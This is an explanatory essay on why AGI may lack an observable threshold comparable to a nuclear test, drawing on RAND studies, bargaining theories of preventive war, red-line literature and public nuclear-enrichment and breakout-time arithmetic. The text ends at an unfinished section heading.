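# Why AGI has no observable threshold comparable to a nuclear test, and what that means for preventive war

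## What does it mean to say AGI has no equivalent of a nuclear test?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. On most definitions, a single system that could do the work of an accountant, a translator and a research chemist about as well as people in those jobs would count as AGI, but a chess program would not, however strong it was. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could do years of a large laboratory's drug research in a week. Some researchers think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems and progress accelerates rapidly.

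If the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, its rivals would have a reason to stop it beforehand, by force if necessary. Scholars of international relations have begun to study whether the United States or China might start a war for this reason, and much of this small literature comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Some of the analysts who doubt that such a war will happen point out that a government would not know when to start it. Other countries can see some of the steps in building nuclear weapons, most famously a test explosion, but there may be no such visible step in building AGI.

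### The terms

A preventive war is one a state starts to stop a future shift in power, when no attack by the other side is imminent. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had not yet started up, was a small-scale preventive attack. A preemptive attack is one a state starts because it believes the other side is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably, but nearly all the attacks they discuss are preventive, because the attacker would fear what a rival's AI might later make possible.

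A threshold is a point in a programme's development that outsiders can recognise when a state reaches or passes it, such as the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. A red line is a threshold that a state declares or privately sets for when it will respond, possibly by force. President Obama drew one in 2012 when he warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would change his view of intervening there.

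A focal point is an outcome that parties converge on because each expects the others to find it prominent. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea, asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange a place. Many chose Grand Central Station, which has no special merit as a meeting place except that everyone expects everyone else to think of it.

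### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" can refer to a technical change, an observable sign of that change, or a political agreement that the sign matters. Iskander Rehman's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, recounts the Soviet case, in which these happened at different times. The technical change was that the Soviet Union could set off a nuclear device, which it did secretly in Kazakhstan. The sign was radioactive material, which British and American weather aircraft collected on paper filters over the following days and weeks. Some senior American officials would not believe that their country had lost its atomic monopoly until they saw corroborating intelligence. Even then, they agreed only that the test had happened. The United States had not committed itself to fight over a Soviet bomb and did not go to war when the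 Soviets built one.

AI could lack a sharp technical change, a sign visible to outsiders, or a shared interpretation of that sign, and lacking one doesn't mean lacking the others. If capability rises smoothly, no technical change is sharp enough to mark a threshold. If capability jumps inside a closed laboratory, outsiders may see no sign of it. If a sign does get out, perhaps a leaked test result, two governments may interpret it differently.

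Rehman's term is "threshold observability", and he is mostly concerned with the lack of an observable sign. He expects no evidence like the paper filters when someone first deploys a superintelligence, and he doubts that either side's intelligence services could tell when AI had properly begun to improve itself. He also expects recognition to lag, since people may accept only gradually that they have AGI, particularly if it does not look like human intelligence.

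The remedy depends on which of the three is missing. Espionage or inspection could supply a sign, but neither could find a jump that never happened. A treaty could give political weight to a sign that has little technical meaning.

### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the case runs as follows.

1. A government that contemplates preventive war needs a moment that justifies it, something it can show its own officials, its public and its allies as a reason to fight now.
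2. Nuclear programmes supplied such moments, in the form of enrichment levels, weapon tests and deployed missiles.
3. AI progress supplies none, because it comes in many small steps and no outsider can pick out the decisive one.
4. One route to preventive war over AGI is therefore weaker than the corresponding route was for nuclear weapons.

The conclusion is limited, because a government might hold back from attacking an AI programme for many other reasons, or attack for reasons unrelated to thresholds.

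### Who holds what

The best-known version of this argument comes from RAND. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the missing threshold as one of several objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for unilateral AI dominance. Mazarr later summarised the commentary as saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also wrote that intelligence about the rival's progress would not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack".

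That summary appears in a later essay, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which goes further than the commentary and gives reasons why no threshold should exist at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to be strong in some fields and weak in others, so that neither side faces an advance in every field. Many of its benefits would take years to become tangible, since someone must still validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. Mazarr therefore doubts that there will be a decisive moment, whereas Rehman doubts that outsiders could see it.

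Mazarr acknowledges that his position might no longer hold if "a single, profound threshold emerged" and forced one side to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. He also grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, so leaders who believed in a sudden and decisive advantage could act on that belief. He sees little sign of such a belief at present. American officials assume that they are ahead, and according to most of the reports he relies on, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual.

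In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) approach the question from politics instead of engineering, examining how continued rapid progress toward AGI would affect international stability. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The AI research newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their analysis: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first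 mover's lead to last.

An observable threshold is not one of the four variables, but it could still affect them, because a government that cannot tell how close its rival is to AGI will struggle to judge whether a strike would come in time. The finding about monopolies is also consistent with this difficulty, though it may have other explanations. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and only has to estimate how far behind its rival is, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to judge both the technology and the rival's progress from outside.

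In the most recent of these works, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but give three reasons to doubt that they would do so over superintelligence. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless.

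These reasons do not explicitly include the absence of a threshold, but the remark about harmless-looking activity comes close, because a training run resembles ordinary business and a test explosion does not. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his co-authors argue that a state might do so again to avoid a rival's decisive advantage. They think this especially likely if it were "evident" that the rival's leading AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion. That condition is in effect a threshold, since it requires both a technical change and a visible sign of it.

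### Where the argument is open to attack

War may not need a justifying moment at all. A leader who expects to grow weaker every year has a reason to fight this year, even if nothing in particular has happened. Smaller actions may also need less justification. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the retitled version of Burdette and Demelash's study, refers to preventive attacks as well as war. A government that secretly corrupts a rival's training run does not have to make its case to parliament or allies.

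The lack of an observable threshold could also make preventive war more tempting. If a government believed that a rival would become unstoppable at some unknown date, and could see that date coming, it could wait. If it could not, every month of waiting would carry some chance of finding out too late, and striking early would start to look prudent. In their 2025 RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that because the critical moment would be so hard to identify, the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger and enter a war that each expects to win. The introduction to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International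 Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, likewise names the "ambiguous pre-AGI period" as one possible source of the greatest risks.

The missing threshold therefore removes an attacker's justification but also increases its fear of acting too late. Which effect is larger probably depends on the consequences of a mistake. An unnecessary war against a nuclear-armed rival could destroy the attacker, so the need for good evidence should strongly restrain it. That need might hardly restrain an attacker considering low-risk, deniable sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which shares at least one author with the earlier commentary, proposes a way to deter conflict that does not rely on ambiguity, which is to make the American AI industry harder to disable.

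The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 was easy to detect compared with advances in AI, but it showed that the Soviet Union had already built a bomb. A state that wants to prevent a rival's first bomb needs an earlier signal, and the earlier stages of a nuclear programme can resemble civilian work. Some of the clarity that people associate with nuclear weapons comes from their use in an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* names a nuclear attack as the clear red line when explaining why nuclear deterrence holds. A state can use that line to decide when to retaliate, but not when to stop a rival from acquiring the weapon.

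The claim that AI progress supplies no such moments is a forecast, and Mazarr's concession shows how it could turn out to be wrong. People could also believe such a moment had come before one did. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which argues for a long contest over the spread and use of AI, describes national security circles as seeing a sprint toward a clear finish line, in which the first country to introduce a discrete AGI capability wins. Officials who hold this view will watch for someone to cross the line, and they may settle on an event that engineers consider unimportant.

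One reply is that focal points can be manufactured. On Schelling's account, a focal point must be prominent but need not be technically significant. A company's announcement that it has built AGI might serve, as might a startling result, a computing cluster above a certain size, or a figure that two governments write into an agreement. Critics of MAIM answer that a line must be clear and observable to be useful. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, faults the proposal for red lines that are "unclear and unmonitorable". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in AI Frontiers, defends MAIM and treats the objection partly as a question of how far deterrence can shape what states perceive as a risk.

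MIRI's complaint applies most strongly to a line meant to deter. Such a line works only if the rival knows where it is, believes the other side can see it, and expects to escape attack by staying behind it. To justify a war, the attacker has to persuade only its own officials, and perhaps its public and allies, even if the rival rejects the whole idea. A manufactured threshold might therefore be enough to justify a war even if it is too vague to prevent one.

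## What does a visible threshold do for a state considering preventive war?

The standard theory of preventive war does not include a threshold. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, shows that two states might fight even if they know everything relevant about each other, including how strong each will become. Real governments know much less, and a visible threshold matters mainly because it can give them some of the missing information.

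### The commitment problem

Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys lives and wealth. Two states that agree about who would probably win should be able to divide whatever is in dispute accordingly and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In his account, preventive war happens because the state that is gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later advantage. Its leaders may mean the promise, but no court or police force will hold them to it once they are strong.

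In the formal version, the two states divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. Each period, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. If there is a war, the winner takes everything from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every later one. C is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much both states value the next period compared with this one.

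From the second period on, the rising state will demand p₂ + C(1 − δ), which leaves its rival only just willing to accept. It cannot credibly promise to ask for less. All it can do to prevent an attack is concede everything in the first period, and that may not make up for all the periods that follow. The declining state attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

or, roughly, if it expects to lose a lot of power compared with what a war would cost it. It need not expect an invasion. Fearon stresses that it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, so a government could rationally attack an AI programme without believing that the rival would ever use AI to attack it.

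Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a version that is easier to put numbers into. Suppose war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, no jump is enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. This is one reason to expect nuclear-armed states to hold back from open war over AGI, but it is a much weaker reason to expect them to hold back from sabotage that would destroy little of the stakes.

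The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell's general condition compares the shift from one period to the next with the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. A state that is declining slowly can keep its large present share for now and put off the decision to fight. Breaking a big shift into many small steps therefore reduces the incentive for preventive war only if the steps come slowly enough. Mazarr's "thousand incremental steps" toward superintelligence would be less reassuring if they all came within two years.

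Powell also discusses a result of Fearon's that seems to favour Mazarr. When states bargain over territory that brings military power, and each small concession shifts the balance only slightly, the declining state gives way a little at a time and they never fight. War can break out if the balance jumps, for example because one more concession would hand over a mountain pass, though Powell finds that the jump must be fairly large if war is destructive. The result concerns power that the declining state itself hands over, so it may not apply to power that a rival develops in its laboratories.

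None of this gives a probability of war, which may be why people who start from Fearon's theory disagree about AI. Burdette and Demelash cite him and judge the risk low in absolute terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk, mostly because of commitment problems. Estimates of the risk depend on how large and fast one expects the shift in power to be, and how destructive the war.

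### What a threshold adds

In Fearon's model, the declining state knows p₁, p₂ and the date of the change. A real government has to estimate all three, and a visible threshold is evidence about them. A threshold can prompt a war, but it can also postpone one, because officials who know that some event must come before the dangerous shift can wait for it.

A threshold also lets a state warn its rival. Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. A public red line is a partial attempt to make that commitment. A leader who has named an event in advance will find it embarrassing to ignore, and the rival knows which step to avoid.

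A leader considering preventive war may also have to justify it to allies and voters. In July 1914 the German Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly he supported Austria's plans against Serbia. Fearon explains that if Germany had looked like the aggressor, Bethmann might have lost Social Democratic support at home and turned British opinion further against him. A leader who can point to a rival's weapon test does not have to ask allies and voters to trust a forecast of the rival's growth.

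The theory also treats each state as a single actor. Powell relaxes this assumption and describes a faction that fights a war because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would be better off avoiding the war. More commonly, officials disagree about how dangerous the rival is and cannot prove each other wrong. They may still be able to agree beforehand on a rule for what to do if a particular event occurs.

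States do not automatically agree on where to draw the line. Hymans and Gratias describe how President Obama drew it for Iran at a nuclear weapon, while Prime Minister Netanyahu drew it at nuclear weapons capability. On their analysis, Netanyahu's line rests on the assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb is practically the same as having a bomb.

### Why some lines hold better than others

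Schelling's idea of focal points explains why governments might converge on one line and not another. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applies it to limited war. Enemies who both want to limit a war may be unable to negotiate, so each has to guess where the other will stop. They tend to choose limits that stand out to both, such as a river or a border. The Yalu River, which separates Korea from China, was one such limit in the Korean War. American commanders kept their ground forces and most of their bombing on the Korean side.

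The best limits are usually differences in kind. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the armies in Europe refrained from using on the battlefield in the Second World War. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, but "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom, and each would suspect the other of edging upward. *Arms and Influence* (1966) develops the same point. Whoever goes slightly past a limit of degree can claim that nothing important has changed, and the next small step is as easy to defend as the last. When the limit is a difference in kind, both sides know when someone has crossed it, and each expects the other to treat that as serious.

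A threshold does not have to mark an important physical difference. A small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional bombardment, but in Schelling's view the line between nuclear and conventional weapons holds because everyone expects it to. A score of 80 per cent on an AI test would make a poor threshold because it differs so little from a score of 79 per cent.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein adds in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that limits on war depend on similarities between the two sides. Each spares the other's cities and prisoners partly because it has cities and prisoners of its own. He is writing about war between people and AI systems, and the AI systems might have neither. Two governments have far more in common, but a limit based on something only one of them has would still be hard to present as a rule for both.

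The enemies Schelling describes also share an interest in keeping the limit. A state facing another state's red line usually does not, and will try to get as far as it can without provoking an attack. *Arms and Influence* gives the example of a child told by his parents to stay out of the water. He puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, but he never plainly disobeys.

In a 2017 article on red lines in nuclear nonproliferation, Altman and Miller compare possible lines, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. They ask which weaknesses in these lines a state could exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. A line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable, and each weakness gives the state a different way to evade it.

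If a line is arbitrary, a rival can step just over it and challenge the other side to start a war over something trivial. If it is imprecise, the rival can choose whichever interpretation suits it. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller quote an American envoy's warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort", a phrase that left both governments free to decide later what it meant. If a line is incomplete, the rival can take a route it doesn't cover. For example, a state forbidden to test a nuclear weapon can still build one without testing it. If a line is unverifiable, the rival can cross it in secret.

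Choosing a threshold that is easier to verify can mean permitting more of a rival's progress. A nuclear test is hard to hide, but a state that threatens war only over a test leaves its rival free to do everything that comes before one. The state could set the threshold at an earlier step, but that is harder to verify.

James Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, doubts that states should care so much about red lines. He argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting one, and he connects this with the same preference for tangible indicators that had led Cold War debates to neglect Soviet goals. Even a visible AI threshold would likewise reveal little about what the rival meant to do next.

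### When the rival's programme is hidden

In Fearon's model the rising state simply becomes stronger, as if through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, so the threat of war can deter the shift. They show that if the other side can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the rising state knows that arming would bring a preventive attack. If it might arm undetected, it may be tempted to do so in secret and reveal its new strength only afterward. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

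Four quantities decide the outcome. Let G be the amount by which arming would improve what the rising state could expect from a war, discounted because it comes later. Let k be the cost of arming and W the value that a preventive war would destroy. If G ≤ k, arming is not worth the money. If G ≤ W, a preventive war is not worth fighting. If G is larger than both, peace depends on s, the probability that the other side detects the investment. Debs and Monteiro call the signal sufficiently informative when

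(1 − s)G ≤ k

which means that the chance of arming undetected is too small to justify the expense. If arming would bring ten times what it costs, the other side must be able to detect it at least 90 per cent of the time. If it would bring a hundred times what it costs, the figure rises to 99 per cent.

A nuclear weapons programme costs a great deal and earns nothing, but an AI programme may pay for itself commercially. That would push k toward zero, and the formula would then leave almost no tolerable level of concealment. On this reasoning, the lack of a visible threshold is itself a cause of preventive war. But the danger arises only when G exceeds W. W would be enormous in an open war between nuclear powers, though perhaps small for covert sabotage.

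In Debs and Monteiro's basic game, arming happens in a single step. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have studied a programme that takes an uncertain time to succeed, while a rival watches it imperfectly and decides when to attack. In the simplest version of the model that Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, present, the programme produces a weapon with probability λ in each period. Let v be the share of the stakes that the rival could extract once armed, and f the share that the watching state would give up by fighting now, counting both its risk of defeat and its war costs. If the two sides cannot reach a deal to end the programme, the watching state attacks immediately when

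v × δλ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)) > f

The fraction discounts v for the likely wait before the programme succeeds. Take made-up values of 0.6 for v, 0.4 for f and 0.95 for δ. If the programme has an even chance of succeeding each period, the left side is about 0.54, which is more than f, so the state attacks. If the chance is one in twenty, the left side is about 0.29, which is less than f, so the state waits. A rational state therefore watches a programme while success seems distant and attacks when it seems close.

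The trouble is knowing when success is close. In the fuller model Bas and Coe give the programme two stages. It moves from the early stage to the advanced one with probability ε per period, and while it is in the advanced stage it can produce a weapon with probability λ. Occasionally the watching state learns which stage the programme has reached. After i periods without such news, its estimate that the programme is in the advanced stage is

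S / ((1 − ε)ⁱ + S), where S is the sum of (1 − ε)ⁱ⁻ʲ ε(1 − λ)ʲ for j = 1 to i

The estimate rises with each silent period, and the state attacks if it passes the level at which attacking is better than waiting. Sometimes the programme is still in its early stage when the state attacks, and in the model these are what Bas and Coe call "mistaken" preventive wars.

The estimate approaches certainty only if ε is at least as large as λ. Otherwise it levels off at ε(1 − λ) / (λ(1 − ε)). If ε is 10 per cent and λ is 30 per cent, for example, the estimate never passes 26 per cent, however long the silence lasts, because an advanced programme would probably have produced a weapon by then, and everyone would know.

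That last step depends on Bas and Coe's assumption that everyone learns immediately when the programme succeeds, which fits AI badly. If success were invisible, seeing no weapon would no longer reassure anyone. With the same numbers, after ten silent periods the watching state would put the probability that the programme had left its early stage at about 65 per cent, compared with 24 per cent when success is visible. When a visible threshold lies at the very end of a programme, a rival that sees it crossed is too late to prevent anything, but until then the rival can be reassured by seeing that nobody has crossed it.

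Earlier signs are useful for diplomacy too. In later work, Bas and Coe argue that states are most likely to agree to end a programme when it is rudimentary or when the other side believes it is close to success, and less likely in between. But *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the 2016 article, lists improved intelligence among the policies that may discourage one potential proliferator and encourage another.

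### An illustrative calculation

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the quality of a signal matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is close to a decisive AI capability, and that a strike is worthwhile if the chance is above 50 per cent.

A 5 per cent probability that the rival is close is the same as odds of 1 to 19. When the government observes a signal, it multiplies those odds by how many times likelier the signal is if the rival is close than if it is not. If the signal is 50 times likelier, the odds become 50 to 19, or about 72 per cent, and one observation is enough to justify a strike. If it is only twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 10 per cent. Three independent signals of this weaker kind raise the probability to about 30 per cent, and the government would need five to pass 50 per cent.

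| Evidence | Odds that the rival is close | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One signal, 50 times likelier if the rival is close | 50 to 19 | about 72% |
| One signal, twice as likely | 2 to 19 | about 10% |
| Three independent signals, each twice as likely | 8 to 19 | about 30% |
| Five independent signals, each twice as likely | 32 to 19 | about 63% |

A nuclear test belongs in the second row. Most AI news probably belongs in the third, because a rival still years away from AGI would also produce impressive results or bursts of spending on chips.

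The absence of a strong signal is also informative. If the signal would appear 90 per cent of the time when the rival is close and 1.8 per cent of the time when it is not, then not seeing it lowers the probability that the rival is close from 5 per cent to about half a per cent. The absence of a weak signal, with chances of 60 and 30 per cent, lowers it only to about 3 per cent. A government with only weak signals therefore finds it hard to either justify a strike or feel reassured.

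The calculation leaves out several things a real government would have to consider. Signals are seldom independent, so five intelligence reports that all trace back to one engineer should count as one. The rival also influences what others see. Fearon notes that states sometimes exaggerate their strength to get better terms and sometimes conceal it to keep a military advantage, and AI companies have commercial reasons to do both. The calculation also omits the value of waiting. A government that expects a clear signal in time should hold off even at 60 per cent, while one that expects no clear signal has less to gain by waiting.

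The largest omission is the source of the 50 per cent bar. If a strike would certainly work, it is worthwhile when the probability that the rival is close exceeds the harm to the attacker from striking divided by the loss the strike would prevent. A bar of 50 per cent means that the feared loss is twice that harm. If leaders thought the loss would be fifty times the harm, because they expected permanent subjugation or the end of their state, the bar would fall to 2 per cent. That is below the 5 per cent they started with, so they would attack without waiting for a signal. The bar rises if the strike might fail or the rival would retaliate. If retaliation raised the harm to 80 per cent of the feared loss, the bar would be 80 per cent, and even the strong signal, which raised the government's estimate to 72 per cent, would not be enough.

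## Which thresholds does a nuclear programme offer?

The visible signs of a nuclear programme show either that a state is approaching a bomb or that it already has one. The earlier signs leave time to act but are ambiguous, since most of them also appear in countries that only want electricity. The later signs, such as the Soviet test of 1949, are easier to interpret but come too late to prevent the state from getting a bomb.

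Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This is usually either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Making this material is arguably the hardest and most expensive part of building a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). It is also the part that outsiders can follow best.

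### The plutonium route

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons. Reactors take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites, but a photograph of a reactor does not show how its owners intend to use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, requires states under full inspection to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. An unreported reactor in such a state is therefore suspicious whatever its design.

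Starting the reactor is a sharper physical change. Before startup, the reactor has made no plutonium, and bombing it would release little radioactivity. But every power reactor also goes through startup, so startup alone does not indicate a weapons programme.

The plutonium stays in the highly radioactive spent fuel until someone reprocesses it, which means dissolving the fuel and separating the plutonium chemically. This releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments downwind can sometimes detect. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three months to turn plutonium in spent fuel into metal bomb parts, but only seven to ten days if the plutonium were already metal. Reprocessing therefore brings a state much closer to a bomb, but it does not prove that the state has a weapons programme, because some countries reprocess fuel from their power stations.

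### Enriching uranium

Only 0.711 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, and almost all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) gives 3 to 5 per cent as the usual range for power-station fuel and at least 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a satellite picture of the building will not show which they are making.

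Physics sets only one of the familiar enrichment levels, that of natural uranium. The 3 to 5 per cent range reflects the design of common power reactors. Twenty per cent is a legal line, above which both American law and the IAEA classify uranium as highly enriched, but the metal's physical properties do not change abruptly there. Sixty per cent is well known mainly because Iran enriched to that level, and it marks no legal or physical boundary. Ninety per cent is a convention based on what weapon designers prefer. A bomb can use uranium enriched to a lower level, though it needs more of it, and the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged about 80 per cent.

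The percentages also give a poor idea of how much work remains. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), using a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac developed in 1941, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* recounts. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the standard formula, which can be written as

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

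F is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, P the mass of enriched product and T the mass of the depleted leftovers, called tails. Each x is the share of U-235 in that material. Since no uranium disappears, F = P + T, and the U-235 must balance too, so

F / P = (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent U-235 in the tails. It needs about 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives

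W = 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

Now suppose the plant starts with 60 per cent uranium and leaves tails at 20 per cent. It needs only 1.75 kilograms of feed and leaves 0.75 kilograms of tails. V is 0.832 for the tails and 0.081 for the feed, so

W = 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081) ≈ 2.2 SWU

The richer tails explain part of this difference. They waste U-235 to save work, as a state in a hurry might. But even with tails of 0.3 per cent, going from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 4.5 SWU. The table uses 0.3 per cent tails throughout and shows how much of the 193 SWU a state has done when it reaches each level.

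| Enrichment | Kind of line | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% | Physical | 218 kg | 0% |
| 4% | Commercial | 24 kg | 66% |
| 20% | Legal | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | None | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% | Convention | 1 kg | 100% |

Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent uranium-235 there are 24, and at 20 per cent only four. Going from 20 to 90 per cent removes fewer than four more, even though the percentage rises most in this step.

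A state with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about two-thirds of the work towards weapons-grade uranium without making anything that sounds alarming. A red line at 90 per cent enrichment would be easy to understand but give very little warning. Lowering it to 4 per cent would give much more warning but forbid the fuel that most nuclear power stations use.

### What the inspectors count

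Outsiders usually learn a plant's enrichment level from inspectors, who take samples, check the operator's records against the material and install seals and cameras. Their reports give rival governments a shared set of figures, which neither side's intelligence services could easily provide.

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 25 kilograms of U-235.

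The significant quantity is partly an administrative choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so any change would be contested on political as well as technical grounds. The significant quantity still gives governments a fixed amount to refer to.

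A state evading inspection can remove a significant quantity of nuclear material at once or in small amounts over a long period. It can also falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site while the inspectors are visiting. Inspectors look for all of these, but they can do little about a plant they do not know exists. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were found in some countries under full inspection, the IAEA began to look at each country's programme as a whole. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

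The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance. It works out the routes by which a state could acquire weapon material, but does not judge whether the state intends to take any of them. Two governments can therefore accept every figure in an inspection report and still disagree about whether the state is building a bomb.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, analysts work out how much separative work remains, given the state's existing stock, and divide it by the amount its centrifuges can do in a year.

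A hypothetical plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year would have a breakout time of about thirteen months starting from natural uranium, because a significant quantity at 90 per cent takes about 5,400 SWU. If the state already had 49 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and accepted tails of 20 per cent, it would need only about 62 SWU, which the plant could do in four or five days. Breakout time therefore depends on how much enrichment the state has already done, as well as on its centrifuges.

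The calculation assumes that the machines run perfectly and that nobody loses time rearranging them. Real estimates have to allow for breakdowns, wasted material and newer centrifuges whose output outsiders do not know well. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* gives 3.8 months for Iran in February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The range is fairly narrow because inspectors were reporting what Iran had. It becomes much wider when analysts have to guess about secret plants and surviving stocks. Iran Watch's analysis of Iran's options after military strikes on its programme estimates that making the fuel for a small arsenal could take anything from less than a month, once secret sites were ready, to several years.

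Breakout time leaves out weaponisation, the work of turning fissile material into a weapon, so even an accurate estimate does not show when a state will have a bomb. The state has to convert the gas from its centrifuges into metal, then cast and machine the metal. It also needs high explosives and a firing circuit, and must make all the parts work together. Analysts leave this work out largely because it is hard to measure. It can take place in ordinary-looking workshops, and much of it needs no nuclear material, since engineers can practise with substitutes.

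The two timelines can differ greatly. According to leaked reports cited by the Arms Control Association, an assessment given to Israel's defence minister in June 2020 put Iran six months from having enough material for a bomb but about two years from having a bomb. The difference can be small if a state has already secretly finished most of the weapon work.

Breakout time nevertheless appeals to governments because it turns a gradual process into a deadline. The Arms Control Association warns that it can create the impression that outsiders must stop a state before it has one significant quantity, and that governments may use this to justify a military strike. The deadline is calculated from a formula and an agreed quantity, and nothing visible has to happen when it arrives.

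### How outsiders detect a test

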